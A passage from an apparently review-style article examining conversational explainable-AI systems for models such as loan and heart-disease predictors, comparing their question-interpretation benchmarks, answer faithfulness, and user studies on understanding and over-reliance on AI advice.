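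Language models don't always ask when a user leaves out a detail. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* tests six of them on the heart-disease version of the Explainability Assistant. When the user hadn't said which patient they meant, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes picked patient 0 or patient 1 without mentioning it. GPT-5.4-mini handled only half of the 34 cases with a missing detail correctly, while the two best models handled 31. A loan officer who asked about "her" at the start of a session could get a fluent explanation of somebody else's refusal. XAgent's list of suggested questions, though it looks clumsier, at least shows the officer that something has gone wrong.

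### Why 94 per cent and 77 per cent don't compare

Krjutškov and colleagues report that their best model interpreted 94% of questions correctly, compared with 76.8% for TalkToModel. The 76.8% is TalkToModel's best result across three datasets; on loan data, TalkToModel scored 63.5%. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the systems answered different questions and the researchers marked the answers differently.

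| System | Test questions | What had to be right | Score of best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalkToModel (2022) | 146 to 200 per dataset, reworded by crowd workers | The whole query | 63.5% (loans), 66.4% (reoffending), 76.8% (diabetes) |
| Explainability Assistant (2026), energy | Two overlapping sets of 100, mostly written by language models | The full set of function calls | 94% and 93% |
| Explainability Assistant (2026), heart disease | 343 turns, mostly written by a language model and corrected by hand | Functions and arguments, or correctly making no call | 89.8% |
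| SimXAI (2026) | 462 single questions and 97 within conversations | The function only | 86% (single), 88% to 96% (conversations) |

Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each dataset, some deliberately hard. One was how likely a group of people would be to count as good credit risks if they were not unemployed, and why, which is nearly the officer's question. Crowd workers then reworded each question eight times, and the researchers removed rewordings that changed the meaning. A translation counted as correct only if it matched the reference query exactly. On the loan data, the best model translated 74.6% of the questions correctly when the training data contained the same combination of operations, but only 44.6% when the combination was new.

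For the energy system, the researchers wrote 20 questions by hand. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro each used them as examples to write 80 more for a separate set, and the researchers checked and corrected the results. Questions generated this way are probably tidier than 400 rewordings by strangers. Models showed no sign of doing better on questions from their own family. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse on the questions from GPT-5 (74%) than on those from Gemini (79%), and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which scored highest, did about equally well on both.

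The language models are also from different generations. In Slack and colleagues' tests, a T5 model trained for the task easily beat GPT-J, a much larger model that learned from a few examples in its prompt and never got above 45% overall. By 2026, models could do the task without being trained for it. Krjutškov and colleagues attribute their gain partly to tool calling and partly to general progress in language models. Their experiment can't separate the two, because they did not run the old questions through the new system. Current models are very likely better at understanding questions, but the 17-point gap doesn't measure by how much.

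SimXAI's figures use an even looser standard, under which a call to the right function for the wrong applicant would count as correct. Scores were higher in longer conversations. The context may have helped the model, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, or the longest conversations may have been easier. Another language model wrote them, and they contain only 71 questions in total.

A high average score can also hide failures in important cases. The healthcare benchmark includes 15 turns in which the request conflicts with the earlier conversation. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which the researchers used in their user study because it was reliable and fast, scored 86.9% overall but handled only two of those 15 turns correctly.

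### Who writes the answer?

After the function runs, the system's designers have to decide how to present the resulting numbers to the officer. This choice affects trust more than any other in the design. ConvXAI and TalkToModel put the numbers into prewritten sentences. The wording can be stiff, but it can't add a reason that the explanation method didn't produce.

XAgent also starts with a template, then has a language model, Llama 2, improve the style of the finished text. The prompt tells Llama 2 not to add or omit any information and to leave anything in square brackets unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues note that lists of values still sometimes came out in round brackets. This inconsistency is harmless, but it shows that Llama 2 doesn't always follow the prompt. For definitions of terms, XAgent lets Llama 2 answer from its own knowledge, and the developers say they prefer an inaccurate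 answer to none. A loan officer would have no obvious way to tell which replies came from an explanation method.

SimXAI's language model writes the whole answer from the function's output, without templates. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by preparing correct outputs by hand and judging whether each answer preserved them without unsupported additions. The answers passed in 93.6% of cases for a model that classifies sentiment and 91.5% for one that predicts heart rate. That is a good result for free text, but roughly one answer in fourteen still added something to the output or left something out, and users can't tell which answers these are by their tone.

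*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* takes the opposite approach, with what it calls a "zero-leakage" design. The language model returns only a list of functions to call and a short description of what it is about to do. The hospital's server then runs the functions, and templates display the results beside the description. The results never go back to the language model, in that turn or any later one. The earlier energy version allowed summaries of the results to reach the model.

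The design was mainly meant to protect privacy, since hospitals may not want to send patient records to an outside company. It also prevents the language model from misreporting a result. Users can see the list of calls too, so they may notice if the system looked up the wrong patient.

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* says little about how this limits the conversation. If the officer asked "What if the most important feature were different?", the language model could not identify that feature, because it never received the chart. It also could not answer both halves of her original question together, as in "Credit history decided it, and a higher income wouldn't have helped." She would have to combine the chart and the prediction herself.

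The guarantee also covers only the results of functions. When the model calls no function, the user sees only its free text. Calling no function is the right response in 97 of the benchmark's turns. Another language model graded the replies to those turns, and the six models averaged between 0.73 and 0.94 out of 1. Some models tried to answer questions about treatment by combining explanations of the patient's prediction. Even with the results separated from the chat, one of the five participants in the user study mistakenly named the chat's language model when asked which model made the predictions.

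### Faithful to the tool, or faithful to the model?

Suppose SHAP gives credit history the largest score, and the chat tells the officer that credit history mattered most. The chat has reported SHAP's result accurately, but the answer may still be wrong about the lending model if SHAP described that model poorly, and careful wording can't fix that.

Nguyen and colleagues state that they tested only whether answers are faithful to the explanation tool's output, not whether that output is faithful to the model. SimXAI does not check the explanation methods a developer connects to it, so an answer can repeat a tool's output perfectly and still mislead. The zero-leakage design has the same limit, since a template will display a bad attribution as accurately as a good one. TalkToModel's score does address faithfulness to the model, but only by choosing among the available methods.

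To answer "What if her income were higher?", the system changes the income and runs the lending model again. If it has the right applicant and the right amount, the result is what the model predicts. The other half of the officer's question, "Why did the model refuse her?", has no such direct answer, because an attribution method has to compress the model's behaviour into a few scores. The officer has good reason to rely more on the what-if answer, even though the chat presents both replies in the same confident sentences.

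Errors at different stages also add up. If SimXAI chose the right function 86% of the time and reported the result faithfully 93% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 80% of its answers would get both steps right (0.86 × 0.93). This is a rough illustration because the two figures come from different test questions. It also leaves out wrong function arguments and bad explanation methods, which would lower the figure.

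### "Conversational" is not one treatment

An experiment on "conversational explanations" may therefore have given people buttons, templates filled by a classifier, or free text from a language model that sometimes alters the results. The officer will notice if a rigid system gives her no answer, but she may not notice if a fluent one answers a question she didn't ask.

The way a chat interface handles language can change a study's results. Nguyen and colleagues replaced only the language-handling part of TalkToModel and kept the same data, predictive model and explanation methods. Participants in their user study answered far more questions correctly with the new version. A tool-calling chat might therefore help people even where a button-driven one fails. Good results for templated answers are also not evidence that people are safe with answers that a language model has rewritten.

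## Do people understand a model better when they can ask questions about it?

Suppose the loan officer questions the lending model about twenty applicants and then closes the chat. She may be unable to predict the model's decision on a twenty-first, even if she liked using the chat and correctly learned from it that a missing credit history counted most against the twelfth applicant. She needs to be able to make such predictions to notice when the model's advice goes wrong, but researchers have tested this ability least. They have mostly asked people which interface they prefer, or had them answer questions with the interface still open.

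### Looking up facts about a diabetes model

An early and very favourable result came from a study of TalkToModel, which translates typed questions into a small query language. Slack and colleagues recruited 45 healthcare workers through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants. They included doctors, pharmacists, dentists and medical scribes, and 43 of them had done no more than read about machine learning online. Another 13 participants had studied machine learning at graduate level. Everyone used both TalkToModel and explainerdashboard, a popular open-source dashboard with similar functions, to investigate a model that predicts diabetes.

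After a tutorial, each participant answered ten multiple-choice questions, five with each interface. The order of the interfaces and the five questions assigned to each were random. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for the model's prediction about data point 49. Participants could always choose "Could not determine", although both interfaces contained every answer.

| Group | Interface | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all questions |
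|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers | Dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Healthcare workers | TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% | 79% |
| Machine-learning group | Dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% | 46% |
| Machine-learning group | TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% | 94% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. It is the better summary because accuracy on answered questions leaves out the cases where people gave up, which happened more often with the dashboard. Participants were also faster with the chat, taking a median of 76 seconds per question, compared with 159 seconds with the dashboard.

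Most of the healthcare workers preferred the chat. Among them, 82.2% found it easier than the dashboard, 84.4% felt faster with it, 77.7% felt more confident in their answers and 73.3% would be more likely to use it in future. A similar share of the machine-learning group (84.6%) found it easier, but only 53.8%, or seven people, would be more likely to use it. Yet their scores had improved even more than the healthcare workers' had. All the answers they gave with the chat were right, compared with less than two-thirds with the dashboard. One of them said they would almost always rather look at the data and reach their own conclusion than get an answer within seconds.

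That participant may have had a point. Someone using TalkToModel could type the question about data point 49 almost word for word and read the answer in a sentence. To find the top features for one patient, dashboard users had to open the right tab, select the patient and rank the features. Two questions of this kind accounted for 47.4% of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard and 44.4% of the other group's. Participants did not have to judge whether a prediction was right, make a diagnosis with the model's help, or answer anything after closing the chat.

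In Slack and colleagues' study, people found facts about a model faster and more reliably with TalkToModel than with existing systems. Slack and colleagues conclude that it can help people understand a model's predictions much better than those systems do, but their results don't establish this, because people can look up a fact correctly without learning it. Finding facts more easily is still useful, since the officer needs them to understand the model.

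### The same dashboard, twice more

The researchers behind the Explainability Assistant, the tool-calling system, have since run two small comparisons of their own. Both used explainerdashboard again.

In the energy study, Krjutškov and colleagues asked three specialists with 10 to 20 years in the energy sector to answer questions about a model that forecasts a building's electricity use. Each specialist answered five questions with the chat and five with the dashboard. Together they got 15 of 15 right with the chat (100%) and 14 of 15 with the dashboard (93%), a difference of one answer.

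All three preferred the chat. They gave it five out of five on whether they would use it again, compared with two to four for the dashboard. However, they had all used the dashboard first, and the second set of questions differed from the first only in the record number, so they already knew what to look for when they opened the chat. Krjutškov and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the chat's scores and ratings.

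Two of the three specialists gave the chat lower ratings, of three or four, for trust and for understanding how the system works. The researchers interpreted this as healthy caution, but it could equally mean that those two didn't feel they understood the system very well. Three people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The healthcare study reversed the order of the interfaces for some participants, which partly controls for improvement with practice. Both interfaces used the same heart-disease model and the same SHAP, counterfactual and what-if methods. But the sample was tiny too. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* reports that ten people took part and that the researchers excluded five because their questionnaires showed signs of AI assistance or other misconduct to get the payment. The remaining five were mostly students in medicine, public health and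 related fields.

All five participants correctly reported the model's prediction for a patient, and how a hypothetical change would affect it, with either interface. The clearest difference was in naming the feature that contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five got it right with the chat, but with the dashboard all five instead named the feature that mattered most across patients in general. The dashboard shows the two rankings in adjacent panels, and two participants wrote that they weren't sure which one the question meant.

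Slack and colleagues' participants had the most trouble with the same kind of question on the same dashboard. So part of chat's advantage in these studies may come from where explainerdashboard puts its charts, and a dashboard that opened on the selected patient might remove much of that advantage. But chat also has an advantage that doesn't depend on layout, because users identify the patient when they type a question about patient 39.

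Some of the other differences are harder to interpret. Two participants could not find a description of the dataset on the dashboard, while four of five correctly described the model using the chat. The researchers treat these results as parallel, although one question was about the dataset and the other was about the model.

The healthcare participants typically rated the chat two points higher out of five than the dashboard for ease of use, clarity and their own sense of understanding, but their ratings typically did not differ for trust or willingness to use the tool again. The participant with the most clinical experience rated the two interfaces identically on everything. All three participants who gave interviews recommended combining the interfaces. One wanted a chat panel inside the dashboard, and another wanted dashboard elements inside the chat. The third thought a graphical dashboard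 suited a clinic better because it demonstrates the user's expertise, a reason unrelated to understanding the model.

### When the rival is an older chat

The advantage of chat may also depend on its design, which varies widely. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 30 lay participants, who asked about a diabetes model using both the original TalkToModel and the version with SimXAI's language handling. They answered nine multiple-choice questions with each version, and some questions were designed to require several turns of conversation.

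They got 92.1% right with the new version and 59.0% with the old one. With the new version, they also needed about half as many turns per correct answer (1.32 compared with 2.70) and spent less time in the chat. They rated its awareness of context at 4.37 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 for the old version, and 80% preferred the new version overall.

The old version's 59% is surprisingly low, given how well healthcare workers did with it in Slack and colleagues' study. There, the conversation broke down on only six of more than 1,000 messages. The two studies asked different questions, which probably explains much of the gap. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' questions depended on follow-ups, which TalkToModel handles badly. Slack and colleagues' headline figure of 91.8% also leaves out the questions that people gave up on. Counting those as failures lowers it to 79%, still 20 points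 above the later result.

An officer might ask either kind of question, so neither figure is the true accuracy of TalkToModel. The same chat can easily look excellent or mediocre depending on the choice of questions. Nguyen and colleagues did not include a dashboard, so their study doesn't show whether the older chat would have beaten one on the harder questions. They describe their result as better understanding of the model, but their participants, like the earlier ones, had the chat in front of them while they answered.

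### Predicting the model with the explanations gone

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, came closer to testing what the officer needs. They criticize earlier evaluations of conversational systems, including TalkToModel's, for relying on qualitative feedback. This is slightly unfair to the TalkToModel study, since Slack and colleagues did mark people's answers, but nobody in that study had to show what they had learned.

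Their own experiment used a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and it had three phases:

- Participants first predicted the income bracket of several people from their own intuition, without seeing the model's predictions or any explanations.
- They then studied variations on these people. For each one they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and read explanations of it. They then predicted the outcome for a slightly altered version of the same person.
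- Finally, they returned to the people from the first phase and predicted what the model would say about each of them, with no explanations to consult.

The two groups differed only in the second phase. One group received a written report containing all the explanations. The other selected questions from a panel, rather than typing them, and the answers appeared in a chat window. The questions included which attributes had the biggest impact and what would have to change to switch the prediction.

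The groups did about equally well in the first phase, but in the last phase those who had asked questions predicted the model better (p = 0.004). As a rough estimate from the reported test statistic, a randomly chosen person from the question group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the report group about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This moderate benefit is the best evidence so far that asking questions gives people knowledge they can still use when the explanations are no longer available.

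It is less clear whether conversation caused the benefit. Mindlin and colleagues suspect that having to decide what to ask made people think harder. If so, a dashboard might work just as well, because its users also have to decide what to look at. The experiment compared the chat with a report that presented everything at once, which is a weaker alternative than a dashboard. It therefore compared choosing explanations with being given them, and the chat format may have contributed very little.

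The exclusions are another reason for caution. The researchers recruited 200 people and analysed data from 107. They removed people who rushed, failed attention checks, or justified their final answers by "work-life balance", a random attribute that the explanations always ranked as least important. The last rule excludes inattentive people, but it also excludes attentive people who misunderstood the model, and the experiment was supposed to measure misunderstanding. The remaining groups were almost equal in size (54 and 53), which is somewhat reassuring, but the rule may still have removed different kinds of people from each.

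It is also odd that the groups did not differ significantly on the tests during the second phase. Perhaps the written report was good enough for a case that people had just read about, and the advantage of asking questions appeared only when they had to remember. The result could also be partly due to chance, which only repeating the experiment could settle.

The final test was fairly easy as well. The people in it closely resembled those in the predictions participants had just studied, and it came at the end of a session that typically lasted 26 minutes. After a pilot with 80 students, the researchers had replaced a diabetes dataset, whose medical terms and numerical thresholds were too hard to understand and remember, with income data that had mostly non-numerical attributes. Loan officers, by contrast, work with files full of numbers and may see applicants who look nothing like the previous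 ones.

The researchers also compared the 15 question-askers who improved most with the 15 who improved least. Those who improved most typically first asked which features were most important, then asked what would happen if a single feature changed. The others more often went straight to single features and stopped sooner. This suggests an order for the officer's questions but doesn't show that the order helps, because people who are good at the task may simply ask better questions. Both groups rated the single-feature questions as the least useful, although the top improvers asked them much more often.

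### Feeling well informed

The two groups in Mindlin and colleagues' study rated their own understanding similarly, even though one later predicted the model's decisions better. Any study that relies on self-ratings could miss such a difference.

In one such study, 30 healthcare professionals evaluated a chat system that explains predictions of diabetes risk with interactive charts, but they had no dashboard to compare it with. Samimi and colleagues built the system, which combines a trained translator like TalkToModel's with a general language model and supports its explanations with scientific evidence (*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*). The professionals approved of the system, which is a good reason to develop it further, but their answers show only how well they felt they understood the model.

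People can also find a model more convincing when they should find it less convincing. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding*, Feustel, Schindler and colleagues gave 80 people predictions about credit or diabetes risk and a chat in which to ask about them. Some participants got a model trained on reversed labels, so it systematically gave the wrong answer. Each participant had two conversations, and in one of them the chat could also offer background knowledge, for example that lenders like to see income paid directly into a checking account.

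In the credit conversations, people who received background knowledge agreed with the faulty model's decisions more than those who did not, with an average of 4.15 out of 5 against 3.30. The researchers had expected this knowledge to expose the faulty model. For the sound credit model, the averages were 3.67 and 3.56. Only 13 conversations with the faulty credit model included the extra knowledge, and people received it only if they requested it or accepted an offer, so they may have been more receptive from the start. The researchers found no clear effect when they pooled the credit and diabetes conversations.

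Still, the result fits Bex and Walton's distinction between explanations and arguments. A remark about what lenders like is an argument for giving weight to bank accounts. It doesn't explain how this model uses them, and here the model did the opposite of what the remark suggests. A loan officer who already believes that savings matter will easily accept such a remark, and may feel that she understands the model better.

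### Reading too much into a chart

An officer can also misunderstand the model when the explanation is correct. For example, she might see on a SHAP chart that the loan amount counted against an applicant and conclude that a smaller loan would have had a better chance of approval, which the chart doesn't show.

For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about mistakes of this kind. All nine had applied for a credit card, and none had training in machine learning. They looked at the case of Alex, whose application for a higher credit limit had received a score of 31 from a model. They saw three explanations one at a time, first a SHAP chart, then a counterfactual, and then an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which is a curve showing how the prediction for one person changes as a single feature varies.

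For each explanation, the researchers asked which three features had affected the score most, whether a particular feature had raised or lowered it, what would happen if that feature increased, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. None of the explanations gave enough information to answer all four questions.

The participants mostly read the explanations correctly when the answer was there, but they rarely noticed when it wasn't. All nine ranked the features by the shape of their ICE curves, for instance by taking the feature with the steepest curve to be the most important. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were those that had mattered most to the original score. Four made the officer's mistake with SHAP. One of them reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be low and Alex needed to raise them.

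Xuan and colleagues call these explanations "leaky". An explanation hides details of how a method works to make it easier to read, but people need some of those details to know what they can conclude from the explanation. When those details are missing, people substitute plausible guesses.

Showing participants more explanations did not reliably help. The researchers put all three explanations on a dashboard, which now contained the answer to every question. Participants tended to stick with the explanation they found most intuitive and use the others to confirm it. One participant ranked the features from the ICE curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves were a good way to rank features.

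They then used a chat in which a language model interpreted each question and chose a suitable explanation, much as in the other tool-calling systems. The chat found the right information easily enough, but many of the misreadings remained. It answered one participant's new question but did not correct an earlier mistake, and after reading the SHAP explanation the participant still believed that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones.

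Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is. The participants had also explained their interpretations aloud twice before they reached the chat, which may have made them less likely to change their minds. But the problem is serious if chat is meant to help people understand a model. Even when the system interprets every question correctly, runs the right method and reports the result accurately, the officer may still fit the answer into a mistaken picture she formed earlier.

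### Getting the chat to correct the mistake

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chat system, Explanation Navigator, that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer each question. If someone looking at an ICE curve asks which feature mattered most, the system replies that the curve can't show this, because it varies one feature while holding the others fixed. It then shows a SHAP chart and explains why that chart can answer the question. The researchers took the idea from studies which found that people give up misconceptions more readily when they learn why the old belief is wrong as well as what is right.

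They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either a SHAP chart or an ICE plot. One group got the explanation with only a short note on what it shows. A second group could also ask questions in a chat that pointed out what the explanation couldn't show but didn't supply another explanation. The third group used the full Navigator. Both chat groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions, without the chat, about two new applicants and their explanations. For six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

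| Condition | Correct answers, SHAP chart | Correct answers, ICE plot |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 49.3% | 40.1% |
| Chat that points out limits | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 76.0% | 72.0% |

People showed these large gains when they could no longer consult the chat. Pointing out the limits helped, but giving people an explanation with the information needed to answer the question helped much more.

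The SHAP results suggest that the chat helped people do more than click "cannot tell" more often, which was the correct answer to six of the ten questions. Accuracy on the four questions that people could answer from the chart rose from 67.6% with the short note to 80.4% with the Navigator, whereas clicking "cannot tell" indiscriminately would have lowered it. Together with the overall scores, these figures imply that accuracy on the other six questions rose from about 37% to about 73%.

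The test measures how well people understand an explanation, which is only part of understanding the model. An officer who knows that SHAP can't show how the model would treat a smaller loan avoids a false belief, but she still has to run a what-if query to find out. The Navigator also comes closer than the other systems to Walton's proposal that an explainer should check whether the questioner has understood. However, it can detect a mistake, such as misreading the chart, only if the officer asks a question that reveals it.

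The chat groups also had more practice. They had to ask at least ten questions and spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those who had only the explanation and the note. The online study didn't include an ordinary chat, because the researchers felt that the interviews had already shown its weakness. No one received a plain written list of what the chart could not show, which would be far easier to provide than a chat. Xuan and colleagues argue, plausibly but without testing it, that such a list would overload people and leave them to work out which limits mattered to their question.

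## Does conversation help people judge when to follow the AI?

People who understand an AI model still have to decide when to overrule it. The loan experiment by He and colleagues is the most direct test of whether chat helps them do this. It compared people who saw only the AI's advice with people who could also explore explanations, either on a dashboard or in one of three kinds of chat. None of the chats clearly made people better at telling good advice from bad. People who had explanations in any format followed the AI more often, including when it was wrong, and those who could type questions to a language model seem to have done worst.

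### How the loan experiment worked

He and colleagues trained a model on a public set of loan applications and picked ten applicants it had not seen, five of them creditworthy and five not. They chose the ten so that the model would be right on seven. In a pilot, 20 people working without AI had been right about 60% of the time, and the researchers wanted the model's advice to be useful but risky to follow blindly. The model was highly confident in two of its three wrong predictions.

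Participants decided each loan twice, before and after seeing the AI's advice. Both times, they gave their confidence and named the three features that had influenced them most. The final analysis covered 306 people in five groups of 61 or 62:

- **No explanation:** the AI's advice and nothing else.
- **Dashboard:** five explanation methods, each in its own tab.
- **Button chat:** the same five methods, which users reached by choosing questions from a menu.
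- **Steered chat:** the button chat, adapted to the three features the user had just named. If the officer had named income, a button might offer to show how income affects creditworthiness in general, and after a SHAP chart the chat would comment on how her three features figured in it.
- **Agent chat:** GPT-4 took typed questions, ran the methods and wrote the answers in its own words.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered four hypotheses:

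- **H1:** Chat gives people a better understanding of the AI system than the dashboard does.
- **H2:** Chat makes them trust the system more than the dashboard does.
- **H3:** Chat makes their reliance on the system more appropriate than the dashboard does.
- **H4:** Steering the chat towards the user's own criteria increases trust and appropriate reliance.

Because they were testing four hypotheses, they required a p-value below 0.0125 instead of the usual 0.05.

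The agent chat was not part of this registered plan. He and colleagues added it later and recruited its 61 users separately, so people were not randomly assigned to it. Any difference between the agent group and the others could therefore partly reflect who signed up. They did randomly assign people to the other four groups, but then excluded 107 of the 352 recruits for failed attention checks or missing data.

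### More following, right or wrong

RAIR is the share of cases in which people switched to the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI was right. RSR is the share of cases in which people kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong.

| Group | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
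| Button chat | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Steered chat | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Agent chat | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

All four groups that received explanations agreed with the AI significantly more than the group without them, and had a significantly lower RSR. The dashboard alone halved RSR, so explanations can cause this problem without conversation. The button chat and the steered chat did not differ significantly from the dashboard on any reliance measure, and the agent chat differed significantly only in its lower RSR.

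The most encouraging result is that RAIR was 0.60 with the button chat and 0.35 without explanations. He and colleagues report this difference as significant, but the overall test across the five groups gave p = 0.026, which is above their own significance threshold. Accuracy did not differ significantly either (p = 0.059). Every group's average accuracy was below the 70% that a person would have scored by accepting every recommendation.

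The published averages also allow a check that He and colleagues did not report. Everyone saw the same seven right recommendations and the same three wrong ones. If a group's final decisions matched a share *a* of the right recommendations and a share *b* of the wrong ones, then

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b) and agreement = 0.7a + 0.3b.

Solving these for each group gives:

| Group | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
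|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% |
| Button chat | 90% | 87% |
| Steered chat | 85% | 85% |
| Agent chat | 87% | 93% |

Rounding in the published figures could move these numbers by up to two points, and "followed" includes loans on which the person agreed with the AI from the start, but the pattern is fairly clear. Without explanations, people were barely better than chance at separating right advice from wrong. Explanations made people follow both kinds of advice more often, and the increase for wrong advice was similar or larger. The agent group ended up following wrong advice more often than right advice, which is possible because the AI's confident mistakes were probably on applicants whose files misled people too.

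### What the abstract claims

He and colleagues report in their abstract that the chat can bring better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but their tests showed no significant advantage for chat on either measure.

Participants rated how well they understood the influential features and the system, and how much they had learned across the ten loans. None of these ratings differed significantly between the dashboard, the button chat and the steered chat. On an objective measure of understanding, the agent group scored significantly lower than the other three groups with explanations. He and colleagues report no support for H1.

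He and colleagues measured trust on three scales, and only one showed an effect. On that scale, people with the dashboard, the button chat or the steered chat found the AI more understandable and predictable than people with no explanation did. The chats scored slightly above the dashboard, which the researchers count as partial support for H2, but chance could easily have produced the difference. They found no support for H3 or H4. Their conclusion describes understanding and trust as "slightly" better with chat, which is closer to the data but still treats a non-significant difference as a finding.

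Chat did not prove more engaging either, although engagement was one reason to expect it to help. On a five-point engagement scale, the dashboard scored 3.33, the button chat 3.20 and the agent chat 3.44, with no significant differences.

### About one loan per person

The steep fall in RSR is based on no more than three decisions per person. People initially disagreed with the AI on roughly three loans in ten, judging by how often they switched and how often they agreed with it in the end. If they were right about 60% of the time on their own, as in the pilot, the AI was wrong on only about one of those three.

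In the second table, participants rejected an average of about 0.9 out of three wrong recommendations without explanations, 0.45 with the dashboard and 0.2 with the agent. The difference between the agent and the dashboard is about a quarter of a loan per person. Averaging over 61 people makes it possible to detect a difference that small, but every participant saw the same three mistakes. The result might have been different with three other mistakes, perhaps ones where the model's confidence was low.

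It is also unclear how people who were never right when the AI was wrong were scored. Their RSR is undefined (zero divided by zero), and counting it as zero would lower the average. This may have happened in the group without explanations. That group switched in 31% of its disagreements with the AI, but its RAIR and RSR imply that it switched in 35% of cases when the AI was right and 43% when it was wrong. An overall rate should normally lie between its two parts. Averaging fractions person by person could also produce the mismatch. Either way, the exact levels of RSR deserve less weight than the direction, which the second table confirms without using RSR.

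### What counted as objective understanding

He and colleagues' objective measure compares the three features a participant named as reasons for their own decision with the SHAP ranking of all eleven features for the model's prediction. The top SHAP feature is worth 11 points, the next 10, and so on down to 1. The researchers combined the points using nDCG, a formula from search engine research that gives more weight to the features at the top of the participant's list and divides the result by the best possible total.

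Suppose SHAP ranks credit history first, loan amount second and income third. An officer who simply copies these three into the form scores 1. A second officer knows perfectly well that the model refused the applicant over his missing credit history, but she also knows about his repayments abroad and decides on other grounds. She names income, loan amount and a feature that SHAP ranks seventh. In the usual version of the formula, the second and third places are divided by about 1.58 and 2, so her score is

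(9 + 10/1.58 + 5/2) ÷ (11 + 10/1.58 + 9/2) ≈ 0.82.

She understands the model at least as well as the first officer but gets a lower score because she disagrees with it. The measure mixes knowing the model's reasons with adopting them. That may be why it correlated more strongly with agreement (0.47) than any other perception or behaviour the researchers compared. People with higher scores were also more accurate (0.33) and accepted more good corrections (0.27), but they gave up more of their own right answers (−0.30 with RSR).

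The agent group's low score is harder to dismiss on these grounds. Its members agreed with the AI as much as the other groups did, and they asked for SHAP explanations significantly more often than users of the button chat and the steered chat. They apparently followed the model's advice while giving reasons that matched the model's less well, which looks more like deference than independent judgement.

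### Did people think they understood more than they did?

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002 in work on how people understand the everyday world. Researchers usually expose the illusion by asking people to rate their understanding of something, having them apply or explain what they know, and then asking them to rate it again. The second rating tends to be lower.

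Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found the same drop in perceived understanding with AI explanations. They studied 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers online, all using a spreadsheet-like interface with SHAP scores for a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. Non-technical users formed a picture of the whole model from explanations of single cases, but felt they understood it less well after the researchers examined their understanding. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes this drop as consistent when people had to apply what they thought they knew.

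Other work makes it likely that many of the loan participants had such an illusion. In Xuan and colleagues' online study, people who got a SHAP chart with a short note found it about as easy to understand as people who had used the full Explanation Navigator, but they were far worse at recognising which questions the chart couldn't answer. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people rated explanations as easiest when they had a good understanding of what was on the screen but a poor understanding of what was missing. AI novices also seem more prone than experts to unwarranted satisfaction with explanations, according to a study covered in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), and more than three-quarters of the loan participants had no background in machine learning.

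The evidence that the illusion caused the over-reliance is mainly correlational. People who felt that the explanations had improved their understanding of the features agreed with the AI more (0.25) and had a lower RSR (−0.29), but were no more accurate (0.05). However, they gave these ratings after the ten loans, so agreeing with the AI often may well have led them to conclude that it made sense. People who trusted automation more in general also reported more understanding and followed more advice, so this trust alone could produce the correlation.

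Two other results don't fit the illusion of understanding well. The agent group over-relied most, so it should have felt the most confident about the AI, but its trust scores were slightly lower than those of the other groups with explanations. And people whose reasons matched the model's gave up their own right answers about as readily as people who merely felt well informed. If false understanding were the whole problem, people who understood the model better should have done this less, although the objective measure of understanding is too muddled to settle the question. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) links the illusion to unjustified dismissal of AI output as well as to over-reliance, so the illusion alone doesn't predict whether people will rely on the AI too much or too little.

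He and colleagues did not test people's understanding and then ask them to rate it again, as Chromik's team did. A follow-up study could do this with half the participants before the loan task, by having them predict the model's decisions on a few new applicants and showing them how they did. If an illusion of understanding causes over-reliance, the test should lower both their rated understanding and their acceptance of wrong advice.

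### Tired, persuaded, or given nothing to go on

A simpler account, which doesn't involve an illusion, is that the explanations could only give participants more reasons to agree with the AI. A SHAP chart shows the model's reasons for refusing an applicant whether or not the refusal is a mistake. Nothing on the dashboard or in the chat marked the bad recommendations, and the loan participants knew nothing about the applicants beyond the eleven features, so they had no equivalent of the officer's knowledge about repayments abroad. This would explain why the dashboard and the button chat had such similar effects. Researchers could test this account by planting some errors that an explanation does reveal, such as a refusal based mostly on an irrelevant feature, and seeing whether people catch those and miss the rest.

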